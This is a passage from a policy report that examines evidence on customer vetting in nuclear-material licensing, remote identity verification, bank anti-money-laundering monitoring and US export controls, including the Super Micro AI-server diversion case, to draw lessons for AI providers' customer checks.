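In its next test, in 2015, GAO leased vacant space for three invented companies and applied for three licences for radioactive material. Regulators turned down two applications but granted the third, even though GAO had made no attempt to make the site look like a working business. According to Exchange Monitor's *GAO uncovers lax NRC security measures*, the official accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities, hire qualified staff and set up secure storage once it had the licence. GAO then secured commitments from sellers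 that together came to a more dangerous quantity, considered attractive for a "dirty bomb", which uses explosives to scatter radioactive material. The sellers did not have to confirm the licence with the regulator, and none of them could see the total GAO was ordering.

Sellers were still the weak point when GAO ran another test five years later. Beginning in 2020, it set up five shell companies with websites in four states, according to the NRC's account. This time the investigators forged the licences. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* reports that two sellers accepted payment and shipped the radioactive material, which the investigators returned immediately. The investigators did not try to buy larger quantities, because those are subject to stricter licensing and tracking, and sellers must check the buyer with the authorities. According to the GAO summary,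 published in 2022, the NRC planned new verification rules by late 2023 but no immediate fix.

These tests are too small to yield a failure rate, because one success in three applications could easily have been none or two. They do show which measures changed the investigators' plans. In both cases somebody had to look beyond the applicant's papers, by visiting the premises or by asking the body that issued the licence. Photographs of documents, declarations of purpose and a company website did not change their plans.

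An AI provider could use the same measures selectively. It could not visit every customer, but in a trusted-access programme with a few hundred organisations, it could video-call each laboratory and phone the applicant's employer on a number the applicant did not supply. Export-control officials make site visits to look for front companies in the chip trade.

### Error rates of remote identity checks

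In a remote identity check, software usually decides whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie shows the same person as the photo on the document, and whether the selfie comes from a live person instead of something like a printed picture or a mask. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products for each of these tasks at a facility in Maryland. It reports the results under code names, so a customer of an AI company generally cannot look up how the product that company uses performed.

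Document checks did worst. In 2025, DHS tested seven systems with genuine IDs from Maryland and California and with forgeries from a federal investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two systems met the minimum standard for rejecting forgeries, three met the standard for accepting genuine documents, and one met both. One product rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 percent of forgeries, so a forgery was more likely to pass than a real licence. DHS withheld the figures from an earlier round because the results were so poor. Arun Vemury, who runs the tests, said only that the error rates were "quite large", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

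Matching the selfie to the document worked better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tried 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all its minimum standards, though three failed to match genuine people more than half the time. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, impostors of similar age, sex or race to the document's owner caused 11 times as many false matches in the median system, and only seven of the 16 systems handled them acceptably. The figure of seven is the relevant one, because an impostor has good reason to use the document of someone who looks similar.

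Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems. Six are active systems, which ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and 12 are passive systems, which only analyse the picture. Only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks.

The table sets the two kinds of error side by side for some of these systems, along with two studies that measured only how often genuine people fail:

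| Test | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| DHS documents, system 5 | 13.8% of forgeries | 0.6% of genuine documents |
| DHS documents, system 4 | Over 10% of forgeries | Over 97% of genuine documents |
| DHS liveness, best passive system | 1.7% of attacks | Under 0.5% of genuine people |
| DHS liveness, active system 5 | 3.3% of attacks | 4.8% of genuine people |
| DHS liveness, active system 2 | 0% of attacks | About 6% of genuine people |
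| Whole check, five systems, people's own phones | Not measured | 10.5% to 53.1% of genuine people |
| Liveness only, average of nine systems | Not measured | 4% in office light, 14% in low light |

The document, selfie and liveness checks protect against different impostors. The selfie and liveness checks can't catch someone who presents a forged document with their own photo on it, because that person really is the one in the picture. Only the document check, the weakest of the three, can stop them. Against system 5, about one forgery in seven would get through. If a provider allowed unlimited fresh attempts, an impostor would need about seven forgeries per account on average, which would multiply the price of an account by about seven. OpenAI's rule that it may block people after repeated attempts is therefore an important part of its check. When someone uses another person's genuine document,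 only the selfie and liveness checks can stop them.

Identity checks refuse genuine people more often outside the laboratory. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) worked with the US General Services Administration and asked 3,991 people to photograph their ID and take a selfie on their own phones for five commercial systems. The best system refused 10.5 percent of them, three refused between 14 and 16 percent, and the worst refused 53.1 percent. One system refused Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. Participants were not told whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again, whereas a real customer who retried in better light would often succeed. But the study also left out people who gave up halfway, some of them for technical reasons.

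Lighting accounts for some of the gap. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial liveness systems on 634 volunteers. The vendors had set the systems to refuse 1 percent of genuine people, and the researchers judged each system by its worst result across three models of phone. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept refusals below 3 percent. Four did when an app took the picture automatically, as in an ordinary online check, and only one did in near darkness. One system went from refusing nobody to refusing 66 percent of people on one phone.

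These rates are much higher than the 1 percent of honest customers flagged in the worked example of 10 million. If a provider asked all 10 million for ID and its system performed like the best of the five that Fatima and colleagues tested, more than a million honest people would fail on the first try. A failed check would therefore be very weak evidence of bad intent. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS advised choosing document checkers with error rates below 10 percent, and the US standards agency NIST has included that limit in its guidelines. With 10 million customers, even a system well below the limit would turn away hundreds of thousands of people.

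NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), also evaluated passive software that looks for signs of a faked face in an ordinary image. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the best of the 82 algorithms caught most attempts, and that combining several worked better. A provider that buys one product gets less protection than the headline result suggests.

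A separate NIST programme tests software that detects morphs, which are synthetic portraits that blend two people's faces so that both may match the same document. NIST measures how many morphs the software misses against how many genuine photos it wrongly flags. It argues that software with no false alarms would be worth having even if it missed most morphs, because each false alarm takes time to resolve. This is sensible when fakes are rare, but it means accepting that many will pass.

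Liveness tests cover things that an impostor shows to a camera. They give little information about generated video fed directly into the checking software, and generated video has improved a great deal since NIST's 2023 evaluation.

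## What banks' customer checks catch and miss

Banks have decades of experience with compulsory customer vetting, which is mainly meant to stop money laundering (making the proceeds of crime look legitimate). US law has required banks to keep customer records and report large cash payments since 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) recounts how banks resisted a duty to look into who their customers were until the attacks of September 2001, after which Congress imposed it with little opposition. A 2016 US rule added a requirement to identify the owners of corporate customers.

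### From a new account to a report

A bank typically screens a customer like this:

1. The bank establishes the customer's identity when the account opens, usually from an official document.
2. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owners.
3. The bank gives the customer a risk rating, which depends on things like country and line of business. A high rating brings more questions and closer attention later.
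4. Software compares the customer's payments with a set of rules, for example on large cash deposits or money that leaves as soon as it arrives, and raises an alert when one of them matches.
5. An investigator closes the alert, refers the customer to the bank's vetting staff or opens a case.
6. If the suspicion survives, the bank files a suspicious activity report with a national authority, which makes it available to the police. In the United States that authority is FinCEN.

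A customer's risk rating from vetting affects how closely the bank's software monitors them, and an alert from the software can lead to more vetting. Most statistics on banks' controls therefore describe vetting and monitoring together.

One early survey did separate them. ACAMS's *Global AML Insight Series* (2010), which a professional body for anti-money-laundering staff produced with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, asked compliance officers at more than 50 large institutions where their meaningful investigations came from. On average they credited 51 percent to monitoring software, 34 percent to employees who noticed something odd, and 14 percent to checks on new customers. These figures understate the effect of vetting, because a customer whom the bank turns away may never become an investigation. But they suggest that when a bank came to suspect someone, it was usually because of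 what the customer did with the account.

The officers also rated comparing a customer's payments with a fixed profile of expected behaviour as one of the least effective monitoring techniques. They gave higher ratings to rules about known laundering patterns and to profiles that the software updated from the customer's actual behaviour. An AI provider that asks customers to declare a purpose and then checks their requests against it would be using a method close to the one the officers rated poorly.

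### Where the 90 to 95 percent figure comes from

Articles on bank monitoring often state that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false positives, but they credit different sources for the figure. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* credits the accounting firm PwC, while The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* credits a legal journal. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, by the screening software vendor Sanction Scanner, gives one figure from McKinsey and a slightly lower one from the research firm Everest Group.

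The earliest data behind claims of this kind appear to be in the ACAMS survey from June 2010, in which compliance officers estimated what share of their alerts were "productive". The average answer was 24 percent, which would make 76 percent of alerts unproductive. But a few institutions with rates above 50 percent pulled that average up. More than half of officers put their own rate at 10 percent or less, and a fifth put it below 3 percent. The survey therefore supports either a moderate figure or the famous one, depending on whether one uses the average institution or the typical one.

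Neither figure measures how many honest customers a bank wrongly suspects. The officers gave estimates rather than counts from their files. The survey also defined a productive alert as one worth investigating, whether or not the investigation found anything suspicious. Some productive alerts must therefore have concerned honest customers, and some closed alerts may have concerned launderers whom reviewers failed to recognise. The survey is decent evidence that reviewers spent most of their time on alerts that led nowhere, but neither it nor the later articles that repeat the number can show what share of flagged customers were innocent.

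### From alerts to investigations

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* gives a better count, though the institute represents large US banks and has argued for looser rules. It collected 2017 figures from 19 members, which reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. That is close to the popular figure, but banks often combine several alerts in one report, so more than 4 percent of alerts contributed to a report.

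Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, law enforcement followed up about 25,600 times, or once for every 625 alerts. The share of useful reports is probably higher, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The American Bankers Association complains that banks typically hear nothing after they file a report.

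The surveyed banks had rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. They filed reports on a median of roughly 6 percent of these customers, and the police followed up on only 0.3 percent. Without the same rates for ordinary customers, it is unclear whether the ratings pick out the right people. Screening against sanctions lists found even less. True matches came to a median of 0.00004 percent, about one in 2.5 million, and some banks found no real customer match.

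These counts fit the ranges given by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It estimates that 2 to 10 percent of alerts become reports, and that under 10 percent of reports are of immediate use to the police. By these estimates, fewer than one alert in 100 leads to a report the police can use immediately.

The last step is an investigation that would not have started without the bank. *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, from the criminal investigators of the US tax authority, the IRS, reports that 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 originated in a filing from a bank or other business. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) estimates that the IRS opened about 2,600 investigations that year, based on figures from earlier years. On that estimate, about 300 began with a filing,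 roughly 275 of them with a suspicious activity report. US institutions filed 4.8 million such reports in fiscal 2025, so about one in 17,500 started an IRS investigation. The IRS is only one of 464 agencies with access to the database of filings, and the others don't publish a comparable number.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts worth investigating, 2010 | 24% on average, 10% or less at over half of institutions | Officers' estimates, ACAMS |
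| Alerts that led to a report, 2017 | About 4% | Figures from 19 US banks, Bank Policy Institute |
| Alerts that led to a report | 2% to 10% | Swift |
| Reports that led to a police inquiry, 2017 | Median of 4% | Bank Policy Institute |
| Reports of immediate use to the police | Under 10% | Swift |
| IRS criminal investigations that began with a filing, 2025 | 11.7% | IRS Criminal Investigation |

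Part of the waste comes from how governments supervise banks. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told the US Senate that examiners grade large banks on what they can count, such as alerts and reports, and don't know whether any report helped to catch a criminal. Banks may be fined for missing a launderer, but they get no complaint for reporting too much. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, describes the result as defensive reporting, in which firms flood the authorities with poor reports to protect themselves. According to Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, many reports concerned conduct that was unusual but lawful. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which each report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times the official estimate. At that rate, 4.8 million reports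 would occupy about 50,000 people full-time, though smaller firms may spend less time on each.

### How much criminal money the authorities intercept

Another way to judge the system is by the share of criminal money that governments seize, and every estimate of it is low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put the share of illicit flows seized and frozen at less than 1 percent. OCCRP's *Criminals May Have Laundered Almost 3% of Global GDP* (2011) gives a more exact UN figure of about 0.2 percent. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports on a government working paper from January 2026, which estimated that organised crime earns at least €139 billion a year in the EU and that the authorities confiscate less than 2 percent of criminal proceeds.

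In the best-known critique, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol concluded that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and costs more than 100 times what it recovers. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the sums behind this conclusion, with about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion in criminal funds and compliance costs of more than $300 billion. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive.

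The total earned by criminals is the weakest number in these calculations. According to Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, an EU report found that the authorities seized between 2.2 and 4.4 percent of illicit revenue. The range comes entirely from two estimates of that revenue, €92 billion and €188 billion, which both imply seizures of about €4.1 billion. According to the report, even the larger estimate was too low. Estimates of compliance spending are also uncertain. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* puts the worldwide total at over $200 billion in 2023, well below Pol's figure for an earlier year.

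Even an exact interception rate would be weak evidence of how well customer vetting works. When a bank turns a launderer away, it holds no money for the authorities to seize. Much criminal money never reaches a bank. Nazzari and Reuter, whose review Sharman summarises, point out that drug dealers receive cash and can spend it on new supplies and living costs without laundering it. Police also seize some money in raids in which banks played no part. Still, the estimates show that governments do not recover a large part of criminal income, since no plausible correction would raise 2 percent to 50.

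Freezing works far better when someone reports the payment, because the banks then only have to find the account. FinCEN runs a programme that asks foreign authorities to stop money that victims of online fraud have just sent. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that its partners froze $182.2 million, or 50 percent, of the $362.6 million that victims and others reported that year, and returned $95.5 million. That rate applies only to reported frauds, which are a small and unusual part of criminal money.

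### Deterrence, the price of laundering and records for prosecutors

Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong way to judge it. Checks may deter some criminals and make laundering more expensive for the rest, and they leave records that help prosecutors. The evidence is strongest for the value of the records.

If checks made laundering harder, launderers should charge more for it. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, wrote that the effect of money laundering controls on laundering prices was unknown beyond anecdotes. After almost two decades of stricter rules, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming "more difficult or expensive".

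Jeremy Weil, vice-president of the FATF, disputed the 2025 verdict at the conference that Sharman describes, arguing that the system is a work in progress and that the FATF's next round of country evaluations will put much more weight on effectiveness. Sharman reports another objection to the paper, that nobody can pass such a sweeping judgement without knowing what the world would look like without the rules. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who claims the system is a success. Judge and Kashyap think the US system is an obvious improvement on having no rules but falls far short of what is possible.

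Launderers' efforts to avoid the rules are some indirect evidence that the rules hinder them. In the United States, people split their cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold until Congress made that a crime. As scrutiny of banks increased, money could move to currency exchangers and money-transfer firms, and Congress extended the rules to them in 1994. GI ACE's *Fighting illicit financial flows* (2026), a summary of anti-corruption research, lists rapid adaptation to new laws among its main themes, which suggests that the effect may not last. Nazzari and Reuter's finding that most laundering schemes are simple and crude also suggests that the controls are limited, because simple schemes would rarely get past tight ones.

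In fiscal 2025, 88.6 percent of the investigations that the IRS criminal unit opened had at least one filing on the main suspect. Of the cases with such a filing that the unit recommended for prosecution over three years, 98 percent led to convictions. These figures support the case for records, but they mostly show that suspects had filings, not that the filings mattered. Two-thirds of the IRS suspects had a cash report, which banks must file for any cash transaction above $10,000. Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, so many honest shopkeepers have one too.

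FinCEN also reports a survey of about 1,400 users of its database, in which 91 percent said the data revealed information they hadn't known. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show, and users have no reason to criticise a free source. Anthony tells a more informative story about William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, who once asked the FBI what it used the data for and learned that agents found it handy for confirming a suspect's name and address. Anthony likens this to a phone book, but reliable names and addresses are a benefit of identity checks, since one purpose of vetting is to make people traceable.

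For example, US police can send suspects' names through FinCEN to thousands of financial firms, which search their records for matching accounts. In fiscal 2025 they submitted the names of 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per name. The search finds only accounts under names the police already have. Its success also depends on how much trace a crime leaves in bank records. The FBI could link 47.6 percent of its active investigations into organised drug crime to bank filings, but only 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism, the lowest share of any programme FinCEN lists. Terrorists probably leave fewer traces because an attack can cost very little.

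### Recruited account holders and hidden owners

A launderer can get past an identity check without forging anything by recruiting someone else to take it. The recruit, often called a money mule, opens an account in their own name or lends out an existing one, then, for a fee, passes on whatever money arrives. Some mules know the money comes from crime, while others think they have found a job handling payments. As with a borrowed passport, every check passes, so more accurate identity verification does not stop them.

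Monitoring is more likely to catch the account, because its activity soon looks odd. Money arrives from strangers and leaves almost at once, and the officers in the ACAMS survey named rapid movement of funds among their three most effective rules. FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* gives a newer example, from reports filed between 2023 and 2025. The warning signs included senders and recipients with no verifiable relationship, payments along migration routes and heavy use of cash near the Mexican border. Banks could not have seen any of these signs when the accounts opened. The $5 billion figure covers money that banks suspected, whether or not a court found it to be criminal.

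Launderers may respond by spreading money thinly over many accounts. In a study Sharman describes, Ferwerda and colleagues looked for this in real transactions from Denmark's Spar Nord Bank and found no suspicious bunching of payments just under a threshold. Perhaps launderers avoided the bank, or perhaps they didn't know its thresholds. Launderers must know a threshold to keep payments just under it, which is an argument for keeping monitoring rules secret.

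Companies hide owners in a similar way, by registering a relative, employee or paid stranger instead. Sharman also summarises a study by Italian researchers of about 100,000 firms that the authorities suspect of ties to organised crime. The small ones were usually cash businesses that mafia members used for laundering. A bank that vets such a firm may find real premises, real sales and a registered owner with a clean record. GI ACE's summary describes the professionals who help set up and run these structures, such as lawyers and accountants, as central to illicit finance. The United States pushed other countries to adopt the controls but has failed to extend them to lawyers and estate agents, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

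Ownership registers were supposed to close this gap by making companies tell the government who really owns them. In the United States they have changed very little. According to the American Bankers Association, FinCEN exempted 33 million small US businesses and still requires only about 12,000 foreign ones to report. A full register would still have depended on companies telling the truth, but it would have given investigators a named person to question and made lies easier to prosecute. Stricter ownership rules also made no visible difference in Findley and colleagues' repeat experiment on company formation firms.

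Some launderers didn't have to fool the bank. Almost every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has paid a fine for breaking the rules, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog, and in many cases the violations involved the board of directors. The blog also cites research that found large fines had, if anything, a positive effect on banks' share prices. Banks earn money from launderers' business, which can give them a reason not to check carefully. AI companies have the same conflict of interest with a customer who buys a lot of output.

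### Customers whom banks drop as a group

These checks also hurt honest customers. Banks sometimes close the accounts of a whole category of clients because they can't cheaply tell which of them are risky. Sharman traces this to contradictory instructions from the authorities, who told banks to drop customers only after judging the risk of each one, but also threatened to fine banks that kept clients who proved too risky. Many banks responded by cutting off entire categories, such as the money-transfer firms that migrants use to send wages home.

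Turning away a small money-transfer firm without vetting it is a reasonable commercial decision for each bank. The firm brings in modest fees, vetting it properly takes staff time, and one bad case could lead to an enormous penalty. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in just three cases. The loss falls on people who had no say in the decision and usually can't prove their innocence, because the bank never examined them individually.

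Nazzari and Reuter found that financial institutions also commonly cut ties with certain poor countries to reduce their own risk. They give the example of South Sudan, which cannot comply with the FATF's recommendations and has faced obstacles to international finance and cuts in development aid. They think the system's costs are high, especially for developing countries, but impossible to quantify. Judge and Kashyap argue that beyond a certain point a country has to trade off effective controls, civil liberties and access to banking, though they think the United States could improve a good deal before reaching that point. Sharman reports research on governments, both democratic and authoritarian, that used money-laundering laws against political opponents and charities.

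### What AI providers can take from banks

The banks' experience supports spending more on monitoring than on identity checks. Monitoring software and alert employees started most of the investigations that bankers considered meaningful, and a verified name was most useful once the police already had a suspect. An AI provider could prepare for police requests by keeping accurate, searchable customer records. If several providers could answer the same request, as US financial firms do, one name might lead to accounts at all of them.

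Regulators of AI companies could also avoid repeating a mistake made with banks. If regulators judged providers by the number of accounts they banned or reports they filed, providers would have a reason to ban and report too much. If they imposed large fines for single failures, providers might exclude whole countries or professions. Telling providers which of their reports had helped would be better, and US banks rarely get that information.

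The comparison is weaker in what each business can see. A bank sees the money move, and moving it is part of the crime. An AI provider sees a question and an answer, but not what the customer does next. A program that scans a network for weak points looks the same whether its user wants to repair the network or break into it. A provider may therefore never learn whether it was right about a customer. In one respect it knows more than a bank, because a request can describe a target or a plan, while a payment shows little more than an amount, a date and two names.

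Banks also have more time to act than AI providers. A bank can let a payment through, review it later and sometimes still freeze the money, as FinCEN's partners did with half of the money fraud victims reported. Nobody can recall an answer that a customer has already read, so for the most dangerous requests an AI provider has to act before it replies. Launderers also have to keep moving money for as long as their crimes bring it in, which gives the bank's software many chances to notice them. An AI provider has similar chances to notice a reseller or a company that copies a model at scale, but not someone who needs only a few answers about a weapon.

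## Export controls and checks on who ends up with the goods

A bank can watch a customer's money for as long as the account stays open, but an exporter usually loses sight of its goods once the buyer takes delivery, and the buyer can then resell them. Governments that restrict exports therefore try to check both who is buying and where the goods end up. In the United States, this is mostly the job of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls goods with both civilian and military uses, including the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models. People who evade these controls may have a real company, a warehouse and a large budget, so BIS's record is a good guide to how well vetting works on well-funded customers.

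### How BIS vets a buyer

Sellers do much of the vetting. They check the buyer's name against several official lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Selling controlled goods to anyone on it requires a licence, which BIS now rarely grants. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, BIS issued 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, whereas the previous administration had issued more than 2,100. Other lists cover military buyers, people under Treasury sanctions, people who have lost their export privileges, and buyers whose legitimacy officials tried and failed to confirm.

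Sellers must also watch for red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs or equipment that wouldn't suit the declared location. A red flag obliges the seller to ask more questions. As *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains, a seller also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. BIS needs this rule because a seller's liability depends on what it knew, so the safest policy would otherwise be to ask nothing. For example, Nvidia, which designs many of the most advanced AI chips, is not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells them unless it knew that the distributor meant to divert them.

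BIS itself carries out end-use checks, which are official visits to the buyer. A pre-licence check takes place before shipment and establishes whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification takes place afterwards and establishes whether the goods are where they should be and in their declared use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), on trade related to Russia and Belarus, describes the process:

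1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes checks.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the buyer or both, and officials arrange the visit.
3. An officer, usually one stationed abroad, visits the buyer, looks at the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating.
4. A supervisor reviews the result and settles the rating.
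5. If the result is bad, the specialist takes action against the buyer.

A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else. An unverified rating means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the business. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist is supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list, which triggers closer scrutiny if the buyer appears on another licence application. An unfavourable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation.

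BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so at most about one application in 565 led to a visit before shipment. For nearly all buyers, vetting before the sale consists of paperwork, and most on-site checks happen after the goods have arrived.

### What two audits found

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers post-shipment visits in China and Hong Kong. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports for a visit, or about one in 14,600. When the auditors examined the records, 99 of the 642 cases were still open, and in 23 of them nobody had made the visit. In most of the other 76, officers had made the visit, but specialists had not rated the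 results and passed them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance requires them to do so within ten days, or five if the result is bad. Half of the 76 cases had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. One supervisor partly blamed the case-tracking system, which cannot send reminders.

The ratio of one in 14,600 makes the coverage look worse than it is. In reply to the Russia audit, BIS pointed out that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm produce, don't merit a security visit. Without a count of sensitive shipments, nobody can say what share of them BIS checked. The 23 missed visits also concerned goods worth only $1.75 million in total, far less than one large order of AI servers.

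The Russia audit covers fiscal 2022 and 2023, when officers made 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS denies licences to export high-risk goods to either country, so specialists looked for goods that might reach them through a third country.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
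| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

BIS argued that the share of bad results, almost 20 percent, shows that the checks work. The checks did find buyers that BIS should not have trusted. But the figure does not measure how much of the trade is diverted, because specialists choose the shipments that look suspicious. If they choose well, the rate of diversion among ordinary shipments is much lower than 20 percent. The results also don't show how many diverted shipments the specialists missed. To estimate either number, BIS would have to visit some buyers at random, and most of those scarce visits would go to honest companies.

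The way specialists chose which shipments to check makes the rates even harder to interpret. The auditors interviewed all eight specialists and found that most did not know or use the guidelines on which shipments to prioritise. The specialists worked through millions of records with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. None carried out a risk assessment. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years.

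The number of checks nearly tripled between the two years, and the share with bad results rose slightly, from 18 to 20 percent. If specialists had started with the worst cases, that share should have fallen as they checked more buyers. Its rise could mean that many bad buyers remained unchecked, but evasion may also have grown after the United States tightened its controls in February 2022, partway through the first year.

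A favourable rating isn't strong evidence. The auditors reviewed 157 checks, including every one with a bad result, and found that the case system lacked supporting records for 111. Specialists later supplied documents for 79 of these, but could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's report of the visit.

BIS often failed to act on what its officers found. Seven of the 38 unfavourable results led to no preliminary investigation. Of the 94 unverified results, 15 never led to an entry on the watch list, and another 19 led to one only after the auditors asked about them. One entry took 706 days. One buyer did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended adding it to the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. The China audit found similar lapses, with 13 bad results missing from the watch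 list. A buyer that fails a check but stays off the watch list can apply again and look like any other applicant. An AI provider would make the same mistake if it banned an account without adding the customer's details to the records it searches at sign-up.

Staffing explains part of this. During the period the Russia audit covered, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, and they did most of its 2,988 checks worldwide. The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many checks of high-risk shipments would be enough. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks in its performance plan, and that limited staff are a reason to decide carefully where to send them. A quota could produce the kind of box-ticking that regulators caused at banks, but BIS cannot know whether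 11 officers are too few without estimating how many checks are needed.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with it with conspiring to send such servers to China without a licence. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Only Sun has admitted guilt, and most of what follows is allegation.

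According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers and pose as their end user. The indictment says the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. Servers worth at least $510 million were diverted this way in a few weeks of spring 2025.

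Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. When Super Micro's auditors came to inspect the servers in August 2025, they saw some of the thousands of non-working replicas that the defendants had placed in warehouses. The defendants used some of the same replicas in December 2025 for a post-shipment check by the Commerce Department.

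Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the three men deceived it, and it has cut ties with them.

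If the allegations are true, the December visit came at least seven months after much of the equipment had gone, when it could reveal the loss but not prevent it. BIS arranges visits with the buyer or its government, so buyers usually know that officers are coming and have time to prepare a warehouse. More visits of the same kind might not have helped, because the same replicas served for two inspections. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers does not show whether the equipment is genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods*, by Avellar and Grunewald, recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering on the labels. It also recommends that they compare the people they meet with a list of names submitted beforehand, because one defendant allegedly impersonated a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

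Surveillance cameras recorded the preparation of the replicas, and prosecutors brought charges about three months after the inspection. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious, so it is unclear whether the inspection helped expose the deception.

The insiders are a bigger problem for vetting than the replicas. Compliance staff did spot the red flag that a customer was buying more than it seemed able to use, but according to the indictment, people with more power in the company overruled them. Customer checks depend on the seller wanting to know the answer, and a salesperson or executive who gains from a deal may prefer not to. Taiwanese prosecutors also suspect insiders. In August 2026 they charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan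 charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). An AI provider could reduce the same risk by letting only staff outside the sales team lift a hold on a big customer's account, and by recording who did so.

### New companies and the affiliates rule
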